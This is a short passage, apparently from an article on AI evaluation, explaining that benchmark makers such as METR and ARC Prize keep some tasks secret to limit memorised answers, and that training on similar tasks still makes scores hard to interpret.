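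Test designers limit this problem by keeping tasks secret. Only about 15% of METR's tasks are public, and ARC Prize also holds back some of its games. Secrecy helps prevent agents from relying on remembered answers, but agents can still differ in how much they have practiced on similar tasks. A model that has trained on thousands of grid games may need few actions in a new one because it learns quickly, or because it already knows most of the rules such games use. Outsiders can't tell which from final scores, and companies rarely publish enough about their training data to settle the question.
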